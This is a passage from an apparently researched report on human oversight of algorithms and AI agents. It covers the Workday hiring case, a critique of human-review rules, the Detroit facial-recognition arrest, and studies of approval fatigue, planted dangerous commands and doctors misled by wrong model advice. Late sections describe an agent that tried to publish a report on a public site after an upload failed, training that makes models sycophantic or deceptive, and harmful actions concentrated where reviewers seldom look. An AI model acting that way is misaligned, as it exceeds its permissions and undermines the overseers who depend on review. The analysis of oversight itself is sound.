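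In July 2024 she ruled that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if they had delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting candidates. Golden (2024) reports that she cited, among other facts, a rejection email Mobley received at 1:55 a.m., when a recruiter was unlikely to have been reading his application. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* records that she dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but kept those of disparate impact, meaning that a practice disproportionately hurts a protected group, whatever its purpose. The ruling established only that Mobley's allegations, if true, would be enough to support those remaining claims.

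The case has since grown. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants over 40 to join a collective age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. According to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), in June 2026 she rejected most of Workday's attempt to throw out newer claims, including one that the software penalises signs of illness or disability, such as gaps in employment. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked her to break up the age group and to refuse permission for wider class actions. She will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

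In its latest filings, Workday calls itself a vendor "that made none of the decisions" in dispute, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The company argues that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, so the court could only judge job by job whether Workday acted as an agent. If Judge Lin agrees, thousands of applicants would have to sue separately, which few could afford. Having a recruiter in the process could then weaken their claims even if she never opened most of the applications.

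Workday also says that the applicants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. That proves little by itself, because most applications to any employer fail. The useful comparison is how often similar applicants failed with the feature on and off. Workday says the data the two sides exchanged do not even include applicants' ages.

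### Green's case against human oversight rules

Green examined 41 laws, guidance documents and policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machine. Fourteen stress that officials must keep their discretion; these include ten documents about American criminal-justice tools and the Allegheny hotline. Seven require human input to be "meaningful" but don't define the word precisely. They suggest that a reviewer should be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand it, and consider all other relevant factors.

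Green's first objection is that people can't reliably do this. Reviewers in most courts and agencies can already disagree with the algorithm, and they often do so badly. Explanations may increase trust in wrong advice, and training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. Green takes a deeper objection from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's work on automation. An agency usually buys an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to check its predictions, even though judging a prediction can be harder than making one.

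Green's second objection is that the requirement does harm even when everyone follows it. It reassures the public that a flawed tool is safe, so officials face less pressure to fix or abandon it. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW institute in Germany, similarly complains in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea". Green adds that the requirement moves accountability from the managers and vendors who chose the system to the staff who operate it. Austria's employment service, for instance, praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but called it a mere "second opinion" for caseworkers when critics attacked it.

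Institutions can also blame the software. In 2024 Air Canada argued before a British Columbia tribunal that its chatbot was responsible for giving a customer wrong advice, but the airline lost the case. Tech Policy Press' *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants* argues that blaming the machine and blaming the employee are both ways to protect the institution from the consequences.

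The evidence for Green's first objection is stronger than the evidence for his second. Many experiments have tested whether reviewers catch errors, while the claim about accountability relies mainly on examples such as Austria's. Green also cites an early version of Albright's Kentucky study as a sign that judges treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score, but her later analysis traced most of that gap to differences between judges.

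### The wrongful arrest in Detroit

Green's main example of misplaced blame is the first known US case of police arresting the wrong person because of a faulty facial recognition match. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for stealing watches. Software had matched his driving licence photo to a still from the shop's security video.

People had reviewed the match, although Green says that the police relied solely on it. According to the *New York Times* report he cites, the police put Williams's photo in a line-up, and a security contractor picked him out. She had not seen the theft, only the video used in the software search. The software had searched for a face that resembled the man in the video, so a person comparing the photo with that video was likely to see a resemblance too. The line-up therefore added a human decision but no independent evidence.

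Representatives of all three companies behind the system blamed how the police had used it. The police chief blamed a sloppy investigation and told a television interviewer that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed". He said the detective and the commanding officer had faced discipline. The chief had also said the system was wrong about 96 per cent of the time.

With an error rate that high, even a careful reviewer could not have made the system safe. Suppose 4 of every 100 matches are right, and a reviewer accepts those 4 and rejects 90 per cent of the rest. She still approves about 10 wrong matches, so roughly seven in ten of the people she approves for arrest are innocent. For certain systems of this kind, the EU's AI Act will require two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. *EU AI Act Human Oversight* describes this as the only place where the Act sets a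 number of reviewers, though there are exceptions for police. If two reviewers' mistakes were independent, only about one wrong match would get past both. But if the same lookalikes fool them both, the second reviewer will catch almost none of the errors the first missed.

Williams sued the city, the chief and the detective, but none of the software companies. In 2024 the city paid him $300,000 and agreed that police would no longer arrest anyone on a facial recognition match alone, or on a line-up that followed directly from one. Two officers faced discipline and taxpayers funded the settlement, while the vendors paid him nothing. The officers investigated badly, as Green accepts, but the chief and the vendors had put the system into use despite public opposition and evidence that such software was less accurate on Black faces. They did so in the American city with the largest share of Black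 residents. The change in police policy addressed part of that wider failure.

### Reasons to keep a human decision maker

Some reviewers catch errors, as the Allegheny screeners apparently did when their software showed the wrong scores. Green acknowledges that study but treats it as an exception. The later trial in Colorado is harder to reconcile with his argument. He says an agency should change or stop using a tool that leaves out something essential to a decision. The Colorado tool's designers deliberately left out the caller's allegation, and children seem to have fared better when social workers who had heard the allegation could also see the score.

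A named decision maker also gives people someone to appeal to. Wu (2019), in *Will Artificial Intelligence Eat the Law?*, suggests that people may accept a court's judgment more deeply than a computer's even when the result is the same. That is an advantage if the judge listens, gives reasons and can change the outcome. If she can't, it is the false comfort that Green criticizes. Laws that let people request human review after an automated decision can give the same false comfort. Green points out that the harm has already happened by then, and that many people won't know they can ask.

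Removing discretion also has drawbacks. If Virginia's judges had strictly followed their sentencing tool, many more young defendants would probably have gone to jail or prison. A fixed rule can't account for a fact that its designers never considered, such as a defendant who missed court because he was in hospital. Green agrees with much of this and does not propose letting algorithms decide everything. He objects to treating a reviewer's presence as proof that a system is safe.

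### Making the agency justify the tool

Green would require an agency to explain in writing why an algorithm is suitable before adopting it for a high-stakes decision. He would forbid some uses, including police facial recognition. For other uses, the algorithm's role would depend on how trustworthy it is and how much the decision calls for individual discretion.

| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
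|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide, with help from the algorithm only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm mostly or entirely decides | People decide, with help from the algorithm only if research shows a benefit |

Under Green's proposal, an agency that plans to combine people and an algorithm would have to show that the combination works. He suggests testing it in the laboratory, first with members of the public and then with the professionals who would use the tool, and continuing to monitor it after launch. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the agency's report. He points to Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's permission to use surveillance technology.

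This would make it harder to shift blame to people lower in the organisation. A police chief who had signed a public report giving a 96 per cent error rate could not easily tell a television audience that only the investigation had failed. It could also give staff a say before their organisation adopts a tool. Adensamer and colleagues observe that the people who must answer for assisted decisions usually have no part in choosing the system. With the Vienna Chamber of Labour, they developed guidelines and an online tool for mapping who is responsible for what before an organisation introduces such a system.

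The demand for evidence may be too strict for small agencies. Even Dane County's long trial could not have detected a modest improvement, laboratory tests might make a useful tool look dangerous, and results from one county may not hold in another. An elected body could address some of these problems by approving a tool only for a limited randomised trial, with permission that expires on a set date unless the agency publishes the results.

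## How far can human approval safeguard more capable AI?

Courts, agencies and employers that use risk scores usually rely on a person to catch mistakes, which that person often misses. Companies now offer much the same safeguard for systems that do far more. A language model can propose a diagnosis and cite sources for it. An AI agent, a language model that can use tools such as a computer's command line, can work through a task in hundreds of steps and ask its user to approve some of them. People who struggle to check a risk score from 1 to 10 might do worse with these systems, though that doesn't necessarily follow.

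A bare score gives a judge nothing to check, whereas a language model can give reasons and answer questions. But a person reviewing the model's advice may then be checking it against material the same model wrote.

### Which conditions for good review survive?

Reviewers of risk scores did best when they had information the tool lacked, the skill to interpret it and the time to use it. It probably also helps if they learn about their mistakes quickly and can disagree with the tool without being penalized. Few of the judges, screeners and recruiters in the studies had either advantage.

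Independent information is the condition most at risk when AI writes the case summary. In Allegheny County, the software fault corrupted the scores but left the family records intact, so a screener who opened them could see that something was wrong. Suppose a language model instead reads the records and gives her a one-page summary with a recommendation. If it overlooks an earlier case, both will make the family look safe and will seem to confirm each other. She could still open the records, but the summary is meant to make that unnecessary.

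An AI that argues for its advice can also persuade people to approve wrong answers. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier experiments by Khan and colleagues in which judges consulted an AI that argued for the right answer in half the cases and the wrong one in the rest. The stronger the AI, the more often the judges agreed with it and the less accurate they became. In ordinary use, a good model is right much more than half the time, so its persuasiveness would help more often than it hurt. But the experiments show that judges cannot rely on wrong arguments sounding worse than right ones.

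People can lose skills they stop using. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6 per cent lower three months after their clinics introduced it. The report says research on such effects is at an early stage, and considers it highly speculative that lost skills could weaken oversight across whole sectors.

Feedback may improve, since a developer whose agent breaks a program often finds out within minutes. But some harms take longer to notice, such as a password that an agent leaves in public code.

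People who use AI agents have a reason to avoid disagreeing with them even when no supervisor or voter is watching, because every refusal delays their own work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the user is supposed to oversee the agent but also wants the task finished.

### Reviewing a thousand actions

When an agent takes many actions, its user does not have time to review each one closely. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, 10 of them harmful. Its user looks closely at 20 per cent of all the actions and recognises 60 per cent of the harmful ones she examines. On average, she examines 2 of the 10 harmful actions and stops 1.2, so about nine go through. The table shows how this result changes when one or two of the assumptions change.

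| Situation | Harmful actions | Stopped | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 10 | 1.2 | 8.8 |
| She recognises 90% of the harmful actions she examines | 10 | 1.8 | 8.2 |
| She examines all 1,000 actions | 10 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| She examines 200 actions that include 8 of the harmful ones | 10 | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| The agent is five times safer per action but takes 10,000 actions, and she still examines 200 | 20 | 0.2 | 19.8 |

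Training her to recognise danger achieves little if she examines so few actions. Examining everything works better, but would take more than 33 hours at two minutes an action. Examining the right 200 works almost as well and takes under seven hours. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends roughly this approach. It states that people cannot approve every action of an agent on a long task, and recommends human decisions at defined points that depend on how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. The gain depends on whether someone can tell in advance which actions need a human decision.

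In the last row, the agent has become much safer per action, yet more harm gets through because people use it more, and the reviewer now stops almost nothing.

Her approval rate would not show any of this. In the first case, if she never blocks a harmless action, she approves about 99.9 per cent of actions, while a perfect reviewer would approve 99 per cent.

### Developers who approve agents' actions

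Software developers already do this kind of reviewing every day. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked users for permission before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. A figure from early 2026 put the approval rate at 93 per cent, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts it at 97 per cent.

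Those rates might be right if nearly every request was harmless, so the company also ran a test with a known answer. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers who believed they were joining a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5 per cent of those that came after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

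Adding the testers' refusals to the automated check as a second line of defence would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0 to only 89.6 per cent. The check missed 116 commands, and the testers caught 6 of them. They would have caught about 16 of them if their catches had been unrelated to the check's. People might be more alert than these testers were if they saw only the few requests that a filter let through or found doubtful, but the study did not test that arrangement.

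Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with the automated check, a change that also makes its product more convenient. The testers were not working on their own projects, so a mistake would have had little effect on them. Real developers might take more care.

Surveys give little support to that hope. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 68 per cent of developers were very or extremely concerned about agents leaking secrets, and 73 per cent knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents. Those who knew of one did not report approving actions more carefully than those who didn't. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers in safety-critical work reported approving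 without close review more often than others did for six of the seven types of action. They may have other protections, such as isolated test systems, but high stakes alone evidently don't make people read every request. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 47.7 per cent of software practitioners said they read permission requests carefully. The planted commands suggest that people may overstate how carefully they read.

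Even a careful user may lack the information needed to judge an agent's request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files (some reports had both problems). For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. The reports show that a more attentive user would not always have been enough, though they can't show how often approval fails because they cover only cases where something went wrong.

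Many actions never reach a reviewer. According to Anthropic, 62 per cent of users have at some point switched off permission requests or told the software not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with requests switched off. Most users may closely examine fewer than 20 per cent of actions.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice from language models

Doctors have more training than most reviewers and see far fewer cases than a developer sees permission requests, but they are still vulnerable to automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and were free to consult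 advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the advice on three of the six patients contained deliberate errors.

Doctors with error-free advice chose the right leading diagnosis in 90.5 per cent of cases, and those with the flawed set in 76.1 per cent. On a broader score for diagnostic reasoning, the averages were 84.9 and 73.3 per cent. If the three sound pieces of advice worked equally well in both groups, the whole difference in leading diagnoses came from the other three patients, for whom accuracy with the flawed set would have been about 62 per cent. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 per cent of doctors in each group consulted the advice.

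The trial compared wrong advice with right advice, so it does not show how the doctors would have done without AI. It also gave one group advice that was wrong half the time, an error rate that a hospital would not tolerate for long.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested a more realistic mixture of right and wrong advice. They asked 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries to answer multiple-choice questions, then showed them a language model's answer with extracts from the sources it cited. The physicians judged whether each source supported the answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

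When the model was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no source supported the model, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought one did. These numbers are small, and the citations were not assigned at random, so the wrong answers with convincing citations may also have been harder to spot for other reasons.

Telling these physicians to ignore citations would be a mistake. The model was right about 93 per cent of the time when most of the physicians who rated a question saw support in at least one source, and 66 per cent of the time when they did not. Where physicians saw support, they replaced 93 of their own wrong answers with correct ones and 15 correct answers with wrong ones. Apparent support was a useful signal, but relying on it failed in the cases where they most needed protection. The experiment also made them commit to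 their own answer before they saw the model's, an advantage many reviewers lack.

An experiment with a more accurate AI had more encouraging results. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which pathologists read slides with and without an AI's prediction. The prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, about 2 per cent. Only 12 of those 120 readings met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. However, the pathologists had information independent of the AI because they could see the slides themselves, and the AI was not a language model writing a confident explanation. It is still unclear whether fluent prose makes people more likely to accept errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this a plausible concern that the studies it reviewed had not tested directly.

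### Does a person with AI do better than the AI alone?

A reviewer can miss many errors and still improve the final result if she corrects more than she introduces. A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, mostly with older kinds of AI. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores in an experiment are spread) better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

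The average combines two opposite results, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) calls the difference between them decisive. When the human alone was better than the AI alone, the combination beat the human by 0.46. When the AI alone was better, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI. People seem able to use a weaker assistant selectively, but they tend to worsen the results of a stronger one. As AI improves, it outperforms people on more tasks.

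Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. The October 2026 run covered 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The second figure suggests that newer AI has not removed the problem, but its margin of error (0.18 to 0.52) is too wide to show that the loss has grown since 2024.

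Only 171 of the 1,955 results include a test of the AI alone, and the experiments vary widely. Vaccaro and colleagues checked the AI agents' work on small samples. The comparison is also strict, because it assumes that somebody knows beforehand whether the person or the AI will do the task better.

According to *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors in a 2024 trial did not diagnose significantly better with GPT-4 than with conventional resources, although GPT-4 alone did well. In later trials of treatment decisions (2025) and diagnosis (2026), AI helped the doctors, but neither trial showed that doctors with AI did better than AI alone.

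These results measure average performance, not safety. Suppose that in every 1,000 decisions, a reviewer makes 20 good ones slightly worse and prevents one death. She would lower the average score in an experiment that counts every error equally, but the hospital should still keep her. The meta-analyses are strong evidence against assuming that human review improves a good system's ordinary decisions. They are weaker evidence on whether a reviewer would stop a rare disaster. The planted commands are better evidence on that question, and those results were poor.

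### Approval as a formality

Mitchell and colleagues argue that companies rely on human oversight without giving people the means to carry it out. Developers and policymakers tell users to check agents' work, but agents produce plans, tool calls and reasoning faster than anyone can read them. Mitchell and colleagues also argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone who mostly approves an agent's work gets less practice at the task and loses track of what the agent is doing, so she is less prepared when it goes wrong. This argument extends work by Bainbridge that Green also draws on.

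On this view, approval mainly protects the developer. Clicking "approve" records the user's consent, much as a judge's signature makes her responsible for a decision that an algorithmic tool shaped. If the agent then deletes a customer's files, the developer can say that it asked for permission. The user may then become a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for a failure they had little control over.

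The evidence that reviewers miss things is much stronger than the evidence that their approval shields developers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is uncertain whether existing liability law can deal adequately with AI, partly because responsibility is spread across developers, application builders, deploying organisations and users. Nobody has shown how far a user's approval would help a developer in court. Anthropic's decision to replace most approval requests with an automated check is also evidence against a simple version of the theory, because a failure of the check is harder to blame on the user. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That may be sensible, since people probably pay more attention to rare and obviously important requests than to repeated routine ones, but the company's experiment did not measure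 how well people review such changes.

One objection to Mitchell and colleagues is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks her to authorise an action within a plan already under way. The difference is real, but it doesn't prove that people can't learn. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on developers' own accounts of boredom and lost concentration, and few studies have followed the same reviewers for long.

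### What better AI and better-placed people can add

AI can also check human decisions. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) studied a tool that reviews clinicians' decisions during a visit and flags possible errors in green, yellow or red. Over time, clinicians who used it made fewer of the common mistakes that trigger a red alert. They gained skill rather than losing it, possibly because they still had to do the work first and the alerts gave them the quick feedback that judges and hotline screeners lack.

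Better AI might also help people check other AI. In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people answered hard questions with a language model that they knew was usually but not always right. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made people more accurate when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. In a second study, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

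Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an encouraging 2022 experiment in which people who talked to a model outperformed both the model and people working alone. Much of that success may have come from a simple strategy of answering when they knew the answer and otherwise trusting the model. This strategy works only while people know things the model does not, and that advantage shrinks as models improve.

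People can still contribute when an AI system is more capable than they are. A larger model may draw on more medical knowledge than any doctor has, but it can't account for a patient having stopped taking her tablets unless somebody enters that information. People can handle such exceptions using information the system lacks, without rechecking the rest of its work. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI divided the work, but they treat this as a possibility to test in future experiments because the studies also differed in other ways.

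People also seem more willing to judge goals than individual steps. Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of permission requests, but Anthropic reports that they reject 39 per cent of the plans it proposes. Some of those rejections are probably matters of taste, and they don't show that users catch dangerous plans. But a user knows what she wanted the agent to do, so she can check a plan against that. The equivalent in a court is deciding how many needless jailings are worth one prevented failure, which better prediction cannot settle.

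Finally, someone has to decide whether to keep using the system, and careful review of a random sample helps with that decision even when it stops little harm directly. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, a reviewer examines a random 2,000 and finds 12 harmful ones, and tests with planted errors show that she recognises 60 per cent. Her sample then probably contained 20 harmful actions, and the full set about 100. Because of chance in sampling, the true number could be anywhere from about 50 to 175, but even this rough estimate may be enough for a manager to suspend the agent or restrict what it can do. The reviewer has to report to someone with the authority to act, so Green's proposal that agencies justify and monitor a tool matters at least as much as the approvals given by the people who use it.

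### Where the comparison with risk tools breaks down

A risk tool applies a formula and has no goals, and its mistakes are unrelated to what the reviewer is likely to check. An agent pursues a task and may take a harmful route to complete it. Anthropic describes an internal case in which Claude could not upload a report to a company drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. The automated check blocked the attempt. Researchers also worry about systems whose aims conflict with their developers' intentions, though experts disagree about how likely serious cases are. If a system's harmful actions were concentrated where reviewers seldom look, the worked example would overstate how many of them a reviewer stops. A reviewer who examined 20 per cent of all actions might then see only 1 of the 10 harmful ones, and would stop 0.6 harmful actions on average.

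A risk tool also makes one prediction per case, which a judge can accept or reject as a whole, whereas an agent's actions build on one another. Reading a customer list, compressing a file and sending it to a website could each be part of a legitimate job, and the harm may be visible only to someone who follows the whole sequence. Studies of judges who see a single score are therefore weak evidence of how well people can follow a plan over several hours.

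The third difference is that a risk tool does not adapt to its reviewer. The Public Safety Assessment gives the same score however often a judge rejects it. Developers train language models partly on people's ratings, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that pushing this too far can make models sycophantic or deceptive. Mitchell and colleagues describe how approvals could have the same effect. Suppose a tired reviewer rejects 60 per cent of bad plans when they are clumsily written but only 10 per cent when they are smooth and confident. If the developer treats her approvals as a sign of quality, training will favour smooth plans, and she will catch fewer bad ones even though her ability hasn't changed. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a possible feedback loop and have not shown it in a deployed agent.

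All three differences make capable AI harder to oversee than a risk score, but other differences make it easier. A bail judge has to predict what a stranger will do, and nobody can check the prediction in advance. Many of an agent's actions are easier to check. A developer can run the agent's code on a copy of the system, see which files have changed and restore them if something is wrong, so she has seen the result before she approves it.
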